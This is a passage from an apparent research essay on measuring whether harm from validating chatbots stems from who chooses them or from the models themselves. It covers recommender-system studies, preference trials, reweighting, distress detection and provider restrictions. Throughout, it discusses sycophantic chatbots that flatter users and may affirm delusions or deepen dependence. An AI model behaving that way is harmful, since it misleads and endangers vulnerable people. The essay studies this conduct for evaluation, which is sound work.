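Chen and colleagues also looked for "rabbit holes", which they defined as cases where someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants, and 1% reached an extremist channel this way. These shares are small, but YouTube has over 250 million active users in the United States, and 1% of them would be 2.5 million people.

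### Bots that follow the recommendations

The browser extension recorded what people watched, but not what they would have watched if they had left every decision to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to estimate this. They started with the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare. For each person, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, to give YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The others chose from YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

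The researchers gave each video a score for its political leaning, based on its channel, and defined the person's preference as

$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$

where $y^{\text{expr}}$ is the score of what the real person watched and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is the score of what a bot watched by following recommendations. If YouTube were pushing people to extremes, the result would be negative. It was positive for all three kinds of recommendation, so the real people watched more partisan videos than the bots did. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and wide for those who watched the most far-right content. With 30 more far-right videos in the first 60, it grew by roughly one standard deviation of the scores.

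However, recommendations can't change a bot's preferences, so the experiment measures what YouTube recommends to somebody whose taste is already formed. The real histories came from people who had been using YouTube's recommendations for years. The results also apply only to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its software to recommend less borderline content.

Research on Google Search found a similar pattern. *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023) describes a study led by Northeastern University that tracked 275 people around the 2018 American elections and 418 around the 2020 elections, comparing the news sites in their search results with those they went on to visit. Political leaning had little consistent relationship with what Google showed people, but a clearer one with what they clicked. People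 with strong loyalties to either party engaged with substantially more partisan and unreliable news than their search results contained, according to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*.

So on both services, users' prior tastes explain much of who sees the most extreme material. If chatbots work the same way, a large part of any difference between the users of two models will have existed before they chose a model.

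### When researchers assign the feed

Another way to separate the effect of users' tastes from the effect of the system is to give people a feed they didn't pick. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in late 2020 (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Some kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. The others got a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top.

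People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. Some GPT-4o users similarly went elsewhere when OpenAI withdrew the model. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. After three months, the two groups didn't differ detectably in political polarisation or what they knew about the election.

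Nearly everyone in the study had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested only what happens when someone switches the algorithm off. Many people nonetheless took the result as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect political views.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, users could choose either feed, and the algorithmic one was the default. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, about 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

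| Feed before the experiment | Switch that was tested | Change in political attitudes | Change in engagement with X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Algorithm on | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Algorithmic | Algorithm off | +0.02 | −0.06 |

The changes are in standard deviations, and a positive change in attitudes means a shift to more conservative views. Only the two figures in the first row are statistically significant. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, for example, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed. Neither switch affected which party people supported.

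The effect therefore depended on which feed people had used before, and it appeared among the quarter of users who had turned down the algorithmic feed. Comparing everyone on the algorithmic feed with everyone on the chronological one would have given an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, by a rough calculation from these figures, which the study was too small to distinguish from zero.

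One of two plausible explanations is selection on effect, meaning that the people who opt out of an algorithm are also those it affects most. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have been to college. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who prefer the chronological feed may differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control.

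The other explanation is that the algorithm had already changed the people who used it. X's algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some of those who switched to it began following such accounts. At the end of the study, 11.7% of those who had switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. If they had gone back to their chronological feeds, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who had used the algorithm for years kept following the same accounts, so switching it off changed little.

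The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern holds up, the people most receptive to the content were also the ones whose views changed most. If the same were true of a model that validates its users, the people it appealed to most would also tend to be the ones it harmed most, so letting users choose their model would increase the harm.

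### Services where people pick their own feed

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, comes closest to a service where users choose among systems with different priorities. Since 2023, anyone has been able to build a feed and offer it to other users. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed people who build feeds and collected data on 88,302 of them, from science news to fan art.

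Few people seem to use this freedom much. The feeds had 1.32 million likes on a network with 31.8 million active accounts. Even if every like came from a different account, only 4% of accounts would have liked a feed, and the true share is probably far lower. *Bluesky* (2024), an early study of the network, found that users who liked any feeds liked more than 14 on average. If that were still true, all the likes would come from about 0.3% of accounts. Among feeds with at least one like, the median had three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

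Likes are a poor measure of how much people use a feed, because people can pin a feed to their screen and read it every day without liking it, and Bluesky doesn't make pins or views public. A feed's operator can see more. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that Bluesky sends the operator a user's identifier each time that user opens the feed. The paper studies the use of a feed that recommends academic papers, with readers' consent. A team could run and study two feeds with different priorities in the same way and ask readers about their mood, health and friendships, but nobody seems to have done so.

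Giving users more control can also mean more work for them. In a trial of Bonsai, a tool for building a personal feed, 15 Bluesky users mostly enjoyed the result but found that it took considerable effort, according to Princeton Computer Science's *What happens when social media users take back control?* People who persist with such a tool are unlikely to be typical users.

The largest experiment on Bluesky assigned feeds instead of letting users choose them. *Detox for Social Media*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, describes how researchers recruited 2,000 Republicans and Democrats for two months around the 2024 election and gave each person one of three custom-built feeds. One feed favoured posts that attract engagement, such as likes and replies, and another was designed to show a wider range of views, not just the most extreme. People with the wider-ranging feed saw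 less toxic content and, after the election, reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed, according to Northwestern University (2026).

That result complicates the idea of taste, because a feed based on people's reactions showed them more of what they react to, yet they enjoyed the platform less.

### Where a chatbot differs

A recommender chooses among things that other people have made. Someone with an unusual fear, such as that his brother is poisoning the tap water, will find few videos about it, and those will be about other people. A chatbot can write as many replies as he wants that agree with him and discuss his own brother, his kitchen and the taste he noticed this morning.

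Google also gives people a page of links to choose from, so the researchers could separate what people saw from what they chose. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so the user's choice comes earlier, when he picks the model. That choice affects every later conversation, including those on subjects he wasn't thinking about when he made it. A woman who picks a validating model because it is pleasant about her poetry will get the same validation when she asks whether to stop taking her medication, unless the service routes that message elsewhere.

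Exposure is also harder to count in conversations. Chen and colleagues could label a channel once and apply the label to all its videos. A conversation has no such label, and the same sentence ("You're right to trust your instincts") may be good advice to one user and dangerous to another.

### When use changes taste

The studies of YouTube treat taste as something people bring with them. But if using a validating model makes people want more validation, then part of the taste that keeps them on the model comes from the model. A simple calculation shows how this could mislead a researcher. Let $x_t$ be how much validation a person wants in week $t$, from 0 to 1, and let $m$ be how much their model provides. Suppose that taste moves towards what people get:

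$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(m - x_t)$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the gap that closes each week. Suppose two people start at 0.55 and 0.45, and anyone above 0.5 picks the validating model, which provides 0.9, while everyone else picks the restrained one, which provides 0.3. If $k$ is 0.1, their tastes after ten weeks are 0.78 and 0.35. They started 0.10 apart and are now 0.43 apart, so the models produced three quarters of the difference. A researcher who first surveyed them at week ten could easily conclude that two very different people had chosen two different models.

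If people tire of what they get, $k$ is negative and the loop drives users away from the validating model. With $k = -0.1$, the person who started at 0.55 would leave that model after two weeks.

The chatbot trials described earlier give some evidence for each possibility. Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots lost some of their extra appeal over a month, but they also left people more interested in AI companionship. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot made people more inclined to bring it their personal problems. Neither trial appears to have let participants pick a model afterwards, so we can only guess whether these changes in taste would affect which model people choose.

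The same doubt applies to the YouTube findings. Chen and colleagues measured hostile sexism in late 2018, before YouTube changed its algorithm, and they note that the old recommendations might have already increased some people's resentment. Viewers' apparent prior tastes in 2020 could therefore be partly an effect of using YouTube in 2017.

A service that learns a user's taste can also keep acting on it after the taste changes. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots on YouTube switch from far-right videos to moderate ones, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. On the homepage, a few were still appearing after 90, and a longer far-right history made them fade more slowly. A chatbot that remembers past conversations might similarly keep agreeing with someone who has stopped wanting agreement. Researchers could test that with simulated users too, but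 they would need real people to find out how users' own tastes change.

To detect the whole loop, a company would need to ask people how much validation they want before they use either model, ask them again at intervals, and record which model wrote each reply. It would need to follow the same people because long-standing users of the validating model could want more validation than new users either because their taste for it grew or because people who disliked the model left.

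Randomly assigning people to models and then letting them choose freely would provide even better data. If taste is fixed, people assigned to the validating model for two months should pick it no more often than people assigned to the restrained one. If 55% of the first group and 50% of the second picked it, using the model would have created some of the demand for it. A company would need about 1,560 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. It would also have to make everyone choose with no model already selected, because otherwise people might keep their assigned model out of habit.

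### Does taste let the system off?

The researchers who documented some viewers' taste for extremist videos think YouTube does harm by hosting them, even if those viewers would seek them out anyway. In the University of Exeter's *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study shows*, Nyhan, one of the study's authors, said of extremist content that YouTube's algorithms are "nonetheless hosting it for free and funneling it to subscribers".

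People's tastes explain why they are exposed to something, but don't determine how it affects them. Most of a pub's heaviest drinkers liked alcohol before they found the pub, but the tenth drink still harms them. In the invented chatbot service described earlier, vulnerable people chose the validating model without being pushed towards it, and it still caused 121 extra harms a week.

A stronger version of the objection is that people denied one source will find another. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research on Parler, a right-wing social network, whose closure had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed, because they found it on other sites. If someone who loses a validating model immediately moves to an equally validating one, then offering the first model added little harm. But substitutes aren't always equivalent. Gauthier and colleagues note that political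 polarisation fell when researchers paid people to leave Facebook in 2018.

A service also doesn't have to give people everything they want. YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than the choices of its most partisan viewers, and those viewers kept using the site. A chatbot company has at least as much control over what its users see, since its own model writes every reply.

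## How can the effect of a model on those who choose it be measured?

A preference trial, which combines random assignment with free choice, can measure what a validating model does to the people who choose it. Neither an ordinary A/B test nor a comparison of two models' users can do this. Medical researchers use preference trials to solve the same problem with treatments that patients feel strongly about.

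### How a preference trial works

The company first asks each participant which of the two models they would choose, then randomly splits the participants into two arms. In the assigned arm, the company gives each person a model at random, regardless of their stated choice. In the free-choice arm, people pick a model as they would on the real service. Some weeks later, the company measures how everyone is doing.

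The effect on choosers comes from the people in the assigned arm who said they would choose the validating model. Some of them got it and some got the restrained one, purely by chance, so the two groups should be alike in everything else. If $\bar{Y}_{VV}$ is the rate of harm among those who wanted the validating model and got it, and $\bar{Y}_{VR}$ is the rate among those who wanted it but got the restrained one, then

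$\text{effect on choosers} = \bar{Y}_{VV} - \bar{Y}_{VR}$

The free-choice arm tests whether the act of choosing a model affects outcomes. If it doesn't, people who said they wanted the validating model and then picked it should fare the same as people who said they wanted it and were randomly assigned it. If the two groups fare differently, the results from the assigned arm may not apply when people can choose their model.

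The free-choice arm also provides a second estimate, which doesn't depend on what people said beforehand. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, show that with only two options

$\text{effect on choosers} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{free}} - \bar{Y}_R}{u}$

where $\bar{Y}_{\text{free}}$ is the rate of harm in the whole free-choice arm, $\bar{Y}_R$ is the rate among everyone assigned to the restrained model, and $u$ is the share of the free-choice arm who pick the validating model. People in the free-choice arm who pick the restrained model should do as well as they would have if assigned to it. Any difference between the two rates must therefore come from the choosers, and dividing by $u$ undoes the dilution.

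In the invented service, the two rates are 5.17 and 3.96 harms per 10,000 users a week, and 1.38% of users choose the validating model. The formula gives 1.21 / 0.0138, or about 88 extra harms per 10,000 choosers, which is correct. A similar calculation shows that making everyone else use the validating model would cause about 6 extra harms per 10,000 of them. The model is therefore about fifteen times as harmful to the people who choose it as it would be to everyone else.

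Asking about preferences first makes the trial much smaller. With the second formula, the company would need about 490,000 people in each group, as in the menu test described earlier. If it knew who the choosers were, it would need only about 1,500 of them on each model, though it would have to question about 217,000 people to find those 3,000.

### From medicine to partisan news

In 1989, Rücker proposed a design that combines an assigned arm with a free-choice arm, according to *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2026). Clinical researchers have also used a simpler design that randomises only patients with no preference and gives the others the treatment they prefer. This is easier to justify to patients, but it measures the effect only on people who had no preference between the treatments.

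Two-stage randomized preference trials are still rare. *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial* (Chen and Wang, 2023) found only six in mental health and addiction. In one, which compared yoga with cognitive behavioural therapy for 500 older adults with severe worry, whether participants got the treatment they preferred mattered almost as much as which treatment they got. In other trials, the effect of getting the preferred treatment was small.

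Gaines and Kuklinski brought the idea to political science in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection* (2011). They argued that if some participants in a randomized experiment can choose their treatment, researchers can estimate its effect separately for people who would and wouldn't encounter it in ordinary life. They didn't ask participants about their preferences beforehand. Knox and colleagues added that question, which is necessary when there are more than two options.

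de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, used the full design to study whether partisan news changes its readers or merely attracts people who already agree with it. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions, half of the participants got an article at random and half picked one. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical except that one opposed legalising marijuana and the other supported it. Participants then answered ten questions about drug policy, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 (most permissive) to 1.

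In the free-choice arm, people who chose Fox scored 0.16 higher than people who chose MSNBC. But among those who preferred Fox, reading the Fox article instead of the MSNBC one raised the score by only 0.035. Among those who preferred MSNBC, the difference was 0.018 and not statistically significant. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimate that if each group had read the other side's article, the gap would have shrunk from 0.16 to 0.10. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between the people who chose each source, at least after a single article.

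The articles had about the same effect, 0.04, on people who would rather have read about groceries. So there was a lot of selection but no sign that the people who chose partisan news were the most easily swayed by it.

### When stated preferences are wrong

In the free-choice arm, between 81% and 84% of people read the source they had named a few minutes earlier, and the rest changed their minds. If we assume nothing about the opinions of people who change their minds, none of the effects remains statistically significant. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues consider this approach far too pessimistic, but their results on opinions also weaken if we assume that such people are only slightly atypical.

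The problem would be worse for a model that few people choose. Suppose 82% of the invented service's true choosers say they want the validating model, and so do 2% of everyone else, who like the idea but would never switch. For every million people questioned, about 11,300 true choosers and 19,700 others would say yes, so nearly two thirds of the "choosers" in the trial would not be true choosers.

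A company can reduce this error by letting participants' answers affect which model they get. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) proposes trials that give participants an incentive to state their true preference. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly honoured a few of their participants' chatbot choices, picked at random. A chatbot company could go further and recruit people when they select the validating model in the menu.

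Srinivasan raises the different objection that the results depend on which alternative is offered. Many ordinary people will choose a validating model over a cold, curt one, but they may prefer a model that is warm and willing to disagree, leaving the validating model with a smaller group who particularly want agreement. Trials using these two alternatives could therefore find very different effects on "choosers" of the same validating model.

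His experiment measured how much people wanted to watch a one-minute advertisement by asking for the smallest payment they would accept to watch it. The computer then drew a payment at random, and people took part only if it was at least as much as they had asked for. Asking for more than their true minimum could lose them a payment they would have been happy with, so their best strategy was to answer honestly. An advertisement for gun control had little effect on average, but it made the issue a higher priority for the people most willing to watch. An ordinary test would have missed this selection on effect.

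A chatbot company could ask subscribers how much they would need to be paid to give up the validating model for a month. However, those who name a very high price would never enter a trial that pays people to give it up, and they may be the most important people to study.

### The closest test with chatbots

Combining the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with the random assignment by Cheng and colleagues would make a preference trial, but no published study appears to have done this.

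The closest study compares AI and human listeners. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a stranger. About two thirds preferred the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot or a stranger, told them which one they would be talking to, and had them chat for five minutes. The main analysis covers 944 people.

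Among people who had chosen the chatbot, those who got it were 1.2 points more satisfied than those who got a human, and they felt they had received more empathy. Among people who had chosen a human, the chatbot was slightly better on satisfaction but no better on empathy or enjoyment. A language model graded the transcripts and rated the chatbot equally empathetic towards both groups. An ordinary trial would have shown a general advantage for AI, but not that it came mainly from the people who wanted AI.

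These ratings cover a short conversation and don't measure harm. Everyone also knew which partner they had got, so disappointment could explain some of the difference. *The effect of patients' preference on outcome*, a paper on a trial of wart treatments, warns that patients who don't get their preferred treatment may become demoralised and drop out. A company could try to hide which model people got by labelling its models A and B, but many users of GPT-4o noticed when another model answered them.

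Using a chatbot also changed what people wanted. Of those who had talked to the chatbot, 70.1% said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues also analysed the month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Among people assigned to talk about personal matters, the share who would take personal issues to an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. The share hardly changed among people assigned impersonal topics. Researchers running a preference trial must therefore ask participants which model they prefer before they have used either, and in a long trial those answers will gradually go out of date.

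People may also refuse the model they get. In the six mental health trials, 28.7% of patients assigned a treatment at random dropped out, compared with 18.3% of those who could choose. A subscriber who wants a validating model and gets a restrained one can open a competitor's app. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) shows that if people can refuse an assignment and go back to their favourite, the trial measures the effect only on those who would accept the alternative. The result would therefore leave out the users most attached to their favourite model.

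### Encouraging people to switch

If a company can't assign models, it can randomly make switching easier. Suppose it shows a random half of the validating model's users a button that moves them to the restrained model, and shows the other half nothing. The effect on people who switch because of the offer is

$\frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{offer}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no offer}}}{s_{\text{offer}} - s_{\text{no offer}}}$

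where $\bar{Y}$ is the rate of harm in each half and $s$ is the share of each half who end up on the restrained model. If the button raises that share from 5% to 25%, and weekly harm falls from 1.14% to 0.96%, then switching lowered the risk of the people it moved by 0.18 / 0.20, or 0.9 percentage points.

This method assumes that the offer affects people only by getting them to switch. A message warning that the model "may agree with you too readily" could make people more sceptical even if they didn't switch, and the formula would wrongly count that benefit as an effect of the restrained model. The method also assumes that the offer doesn't cause anyone to stay with the validating model who would otherwise have switched. Some people might do so because the company seemed to want them to leave it.

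The people who switch because of a button probably also have a mild preference. Knox and colleagues note that in such designs, people's treatment reflects their voluntary choice. A man who regards his chatbot as his only friend will ignore the button, so the result doesn't measure the model's effect on him. An encouragement trial also needs far more people. With these numbers, detecting the effect in one week would take about 53,000 choosers in each half, compared with about 1,500 if the company could assign them directly.

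### Learning from a retirement

When a company retires a model, everyone who chose it has to stop, whatever their preference. That makes retirement a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't arrange but can learn from. They could compare how much distress changed among the model's former users with how much it changed among everyone else:

$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{choosers}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{others}}$

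Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday season or a new detector. The difference is the effect of the retirement if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This is a strong assumption, because people in a crisis often improve after a while whatever happens, so a group with more of them may improve faster.

Grief is the bigger difficulty, because the retirement takes away something people loved as well as a possible cause of harm. Even in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. It also rose among people with cold chatbots.

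Suppose people who choose the validating model have a weekly crisis rate of 1.2%, which would fall to 0.3% without the model. Suppose also that grief over the model's retirement adds one percentage point in the first month, and that this effect halves each month. The rate would be 1.3% in the first month, 0.8% in the second and about 0.4% in the fourth. A researcher who stopped after the first month would see that the rate had risen from 1.2% to 1.3% and wrongly conclude that the model had been protecting people.

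Following users for longer helps, although many will have left the service by then. The "before" period has to end before the announcement, because people can start grieving as soon as they hear the news. For GPT-4o, it would ideally also end before September 2025, when OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to other models.

A company could learn more by retiring a model in stages. If OpenAI removed GPT-5.6 Sol for a random half of its users in December and for the other half two months later, researchers could compare the two halves during those two months. The difference between them would still include users' grief at losing the model. To estimate the grief separately, researchers could study the retirement of a model that people loved just as much but that was no more validating than its replacement.

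### Reweighting to the same user mix

A company can also compare its models without changing anything for users. It divides users into groups by risk, works out each model's rate of harm in each group, and calculates what the overall rates would be if the models had the same mix of users.

In the invented service, 29% of the validating model's users are vulnerable, compared with 1.6% of the restrained model's. If the restrained model had the validating model's user mix, its weekly rate of harm would be 0.29 × 1% + 0.71 × 0.02%, or about 0.30%. The validating model's actual rate is 1.18%, so the estimated effect on choosers is 0.88 percentage points. This matches the preference trial's estimate, and the company can calculate it without running an experiment.

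Reweighting works here because the people in the example differ only in vulnerability. In reality, vulnerable people who choose the validating model may already be struggling more than those who don't. Suppose those who choose it would have had a weekly risk of 2% on the restrained model, not 1%. Reweighting would still use 1%, because that is the rate among the vulnerable people who stayed on the restrained model. The company would conclude that the validating model adds 3 percentage points to their risk when it adds 2.

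Reweighting corrects only for traits that somebody has measured. Companies know a user's approximate age, subscription and hours of use, but they rarely know who has just lost a job. They should also measure the traits before people start using the model. If a model that validates its users makes them lonelier, adjusting for their current loneliness removes part of that harm from the estimate.

### What a provider could publish

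A few figures for each model would let outsiders see much more than a prevalence figure for the whole service. For the invented service, they would look like this:

| | Restrained model | Validating model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Share of harms | 68% | 32% |
| Weekly rate among vulnerable users | 1% | 4% |
| Weekly rate among other users | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Weekly rate, all of the model's users | 0.036% | 1.18% |
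| Weekly rate at the whole service's user mix | 0.040% | 0.109% |

The first two rows show that harm is concentrated. The last two show how much of the difference between the models comes from their mix of users. The validating model's rate is 33 times the other model's in the raw figures, but less than 3 times once both models have the same mix. If the company kept that mix fixed from year to year, a change in the last row could not come from vulnerable people moving between the models.

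The company could report that movement separately. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 vulnerable users on the validating model leave it each month and 500 others take their place. The total stays at 4,000, but up to 10,000 different vulnerable users will have used the model within a year. Knowing how many vulnerable users left the service altogether would also help.

These figures would show whether a preference trial was urgent, but as with any reweighting, they still wouldn't prove that the validating model caused the harm.

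### Detecting distress

All of this requires the company to know who is vulnerable and who has come to harm, which usually means having software read people's conversations. Suppose 0.15% of users have a condition, the detector catches 80% of them, and it wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The share of flagged users who really have the condition is

$\frac{0.0015 \times 0.8}{0.0015 \times 0.8 + 0.9985 \times 0.005} = 0.19$

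Among 100,000 users, the detector would correctly flag 120 people and wrongly flag 499. Most of the people counted in a published rate of "at-risk users" would then not be at risk.

If the company knows the detector's error rates, it can estimate the true share of users with the condition from the share it flagged:

$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$

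But the formula is very sensitive to small mistakes. Here the detector flags 0.62% of users, and the formula correctly gives 0.15%. If the company thought the false alarm rate was 0.45% when it was actually 0.5%, it would get 0.21%, which is 40% too high.

Comparing models adds another problem because the model's own wording may trigger the detector. A warm reply ("I'm so glad you told me, I'm always here for you") can make an ordinary conversation look like one between a distressed person and their only confidant. If the false alarm rate were 0.5% for the restrained model and 0.7% for the validating one, the validating model would appear to have about 0.2 percentage points more users in distress, even if neither model had affected anyone. That difference exceeds the condition's true prevalence.

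The company could have the detector read only the user's messages, although people tend to adopt the tone of whoever they are talking to. A better check is to have clinicians review a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from each model, with the model's replies hidden. The company could then estimate the detector's error rates separately for each model. Because the condition is rare, the unflagged sample would have to be very large to show how many cases the detector misses.

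Privacy is harder to solve. A label such as "possible psychosis" is sensitive health information, and a person who tells a chatbot about strange voices hasn't asked for a diagnosis. Software can count such conversations without anyone reading them, as in Anthropic's study of Claude, and a company could delete the labels after counting. But following at-risk users from one model to another, which gives the most informative figure, requires keeping the labels attached to accounts for months, and that is also the most intrusive record.

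Volunteers can agree to answer questionnaires and to have their answers linked to their model choices. These answers would give better information about their health than a detector could, but people who are paranoid or in crisis are unlikely to volunteer.

### Trials with people at risk

To measure the validating model's effect on the people who choose it, the company can recruit some of them, leave a random half on that model, and move the other half to the restrained model with their consent. Nobody ends up on a riskier model than the one they picked, which matters because researchers can't easily justify assigning a suicidal person to a model they suspect is dangerous. Researchers would need to assign the validating model to people who prefer the restrained one only to estimate the average effect across all users.

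The people who are moved could still suffer, especially if the validating model was comforting them. The trial by Kirk and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, informed consent and continuous monitoring of participants' welfare. A trial with vulnerable people would need all of these and a rule for stopping early if one group did clearly worse.

Researchers would also have to help anyone who showed signs of a crisis, whichever model that person was using. This would prevent some of the harm the trial was meant to count, so it would make sense to measure earlier warning signs, such as lost sleep, fewer meetings with friends or growing certainty about a false belief. These are also much more common than psychiatric emergencies, so the trial could be smaller.

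Some tests don't involve users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 language models from 17 companies and measured how strongly each reply supported the user's leaning. The ordinary chatbot in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average model, and the more sycophantic version was far more so than any model on the market. Anyone can run such a test to see how much the models on offer differ. If the difference is small, choosing between them can do only limited harm.

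For riskier conversations, researchers can simulate the user. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious harm, including suicides and psychotic episodes. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios with people of different ages, sexes and incomes, whose symptoms worsened in stages. Four language models then answered the simulated users, in conversations totalling 157,054 turns. Another model graded the replies and judged that 37% made further harm more likely. The four models tended to do worse with elderly users.

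Simulations can test situations that no ethics board would allow researchers to put thousands of real people through. They can also give every model exactly the same users, which removes selection. But the 37% is a share of replies in scenarios built around disasters, so it doesn't show how often chatbots harm people in ordinary use. The grader, GPT-5-mini, graded each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could have missed harm that builds up gradually. It is also closely related to GPT-5, which wrote the scenarios and was one of the models tested.

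The simulated users also followed a planned decline that the models' replies couldn't change, so the study measured how models respond to people in trouble, not how the responses affect them. The simulated users didn't choose their model either. A company could use such tests to decide which models are too dangerous to include in a trial, but it would still need to study real people who choose a model to find out how it affects them.

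## Should providers restrict the choice?

Providers have to decide what to offer before anyone has run trials of how a validating model affects the people who choose it. They can withdraw the model, or keep it and limit who can use it, when it answers or how much it agrees with them. In the invented service described earlier, the model adds 121 harms a week, almost all because 4,000 vulnerable people choose it and it raises their weekly risk by 3 percentage points. A restriction can reduce the number of people who choose the model or the risk it adds.

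### What each measure does to the sorting

If the company retires the validating model, everyone who stays on the service gets the restrained one, including people the validating model was helping.

Routing sensitive messages to another model doesn't change which users choose each model. How much it reduces the added risk depends on how much of the harm comes from messages the software recognises as sensitive. It would do little for a man whose delusion grows over weeks of cheerful talk about mathematics.

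An age limit excludes one vulnerable group, minors, but does not protect vulnerable adults. Some teenagers will get past the check, probably those who want the model most, since effort tends to deter people with a mild preference first.

Like a menu label, a warning could shift the mix of users in either direction, depending on who heeds it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether prompts to reflect, warnings about later consequences, or labels describing a model's style can change what people prefer.

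Finally, a company can let style vary but hold every option to the same minimum standard on delusions, self-harm and dependence. A friendly option may praise a poem that a curt one would criticise, but neither may affirm a user's delusion that the neighbours are spying on them. The company doesn't need to know in advance who is vulnerable, because the standard applies to everyone, but the model still has to recognise a delusion when a user describes one.

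The table shows how these measures would affect the invented service, assuming that routing prevents half of the added harm and that the shared minimum cuts the added risk for vulnerable people from 3 percentage points to 0.5. For the age limit, the assumptions are that 25% of the vulnerable choosers and 5% of the others are under 18, and that half of these minors get past the check.

| Measure | Vulnerable choosers | Other choosers | Vulnerable share of choosers | Extra harms a week |
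|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4,000 | 9,800 | 29% | 121 |
| Retirement, and everyone moves to the restrained model | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| Routing | 4,000 | 9,800 | 29% | 60 |
| Age limit | 3,500 | 9,555 | 27% | 106 |
| Warning that deters 10% of vulnerable choosers and 50% of others | 3,600 | 4,900 | 42% | 108 |
| Warning that deters 50% of vulnerable choosers and 10% of others | 2,000 | 8,820 | 18% | 61 |
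| Shared minimum | 4,000 | 9,800 | 29% | 21 |

The first warning leads more than a third of the model's users to switch but prevents only about a tenth of the harm. A company that judged the warning by how many people switched would overestimate how much harm it prevented.

The shared minimum looks good here because the example assumes it works. A tester can check whether a single reply confirms a delusion, but dependence may develop over months of replies that are each harmless. Warmth and agreement may also be hard to separate in training. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research, some of it their own, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

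A strict minimum would also take away something people want. In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, all three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so people who picked the sycophantic one seem to have wanted the affirmation itself.

### Reasons to leave the choice to users

Adults choose many things that are not good for them, and most people think they should be free to. Someone can hire a gentle or a harsh personal trainer without asking the gym's permission. A chatbot is more intimate than a trainer, because people use it to write, plan and think. A company that removes a model, perhaps partly to save money, changes how its users do all three.

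Many users also get comfort from these chatbots. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, students who treated an early version of the companion app Replika as a friend commonly reported less anxiety and a feeling of support. Others used it like a therapist. These are self-reports, and students who got nothing from the app may have stopped using it before anyone asked them. But in the randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people assigned the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those assigned the other two, though their general well-being was no better at the end of the trial.

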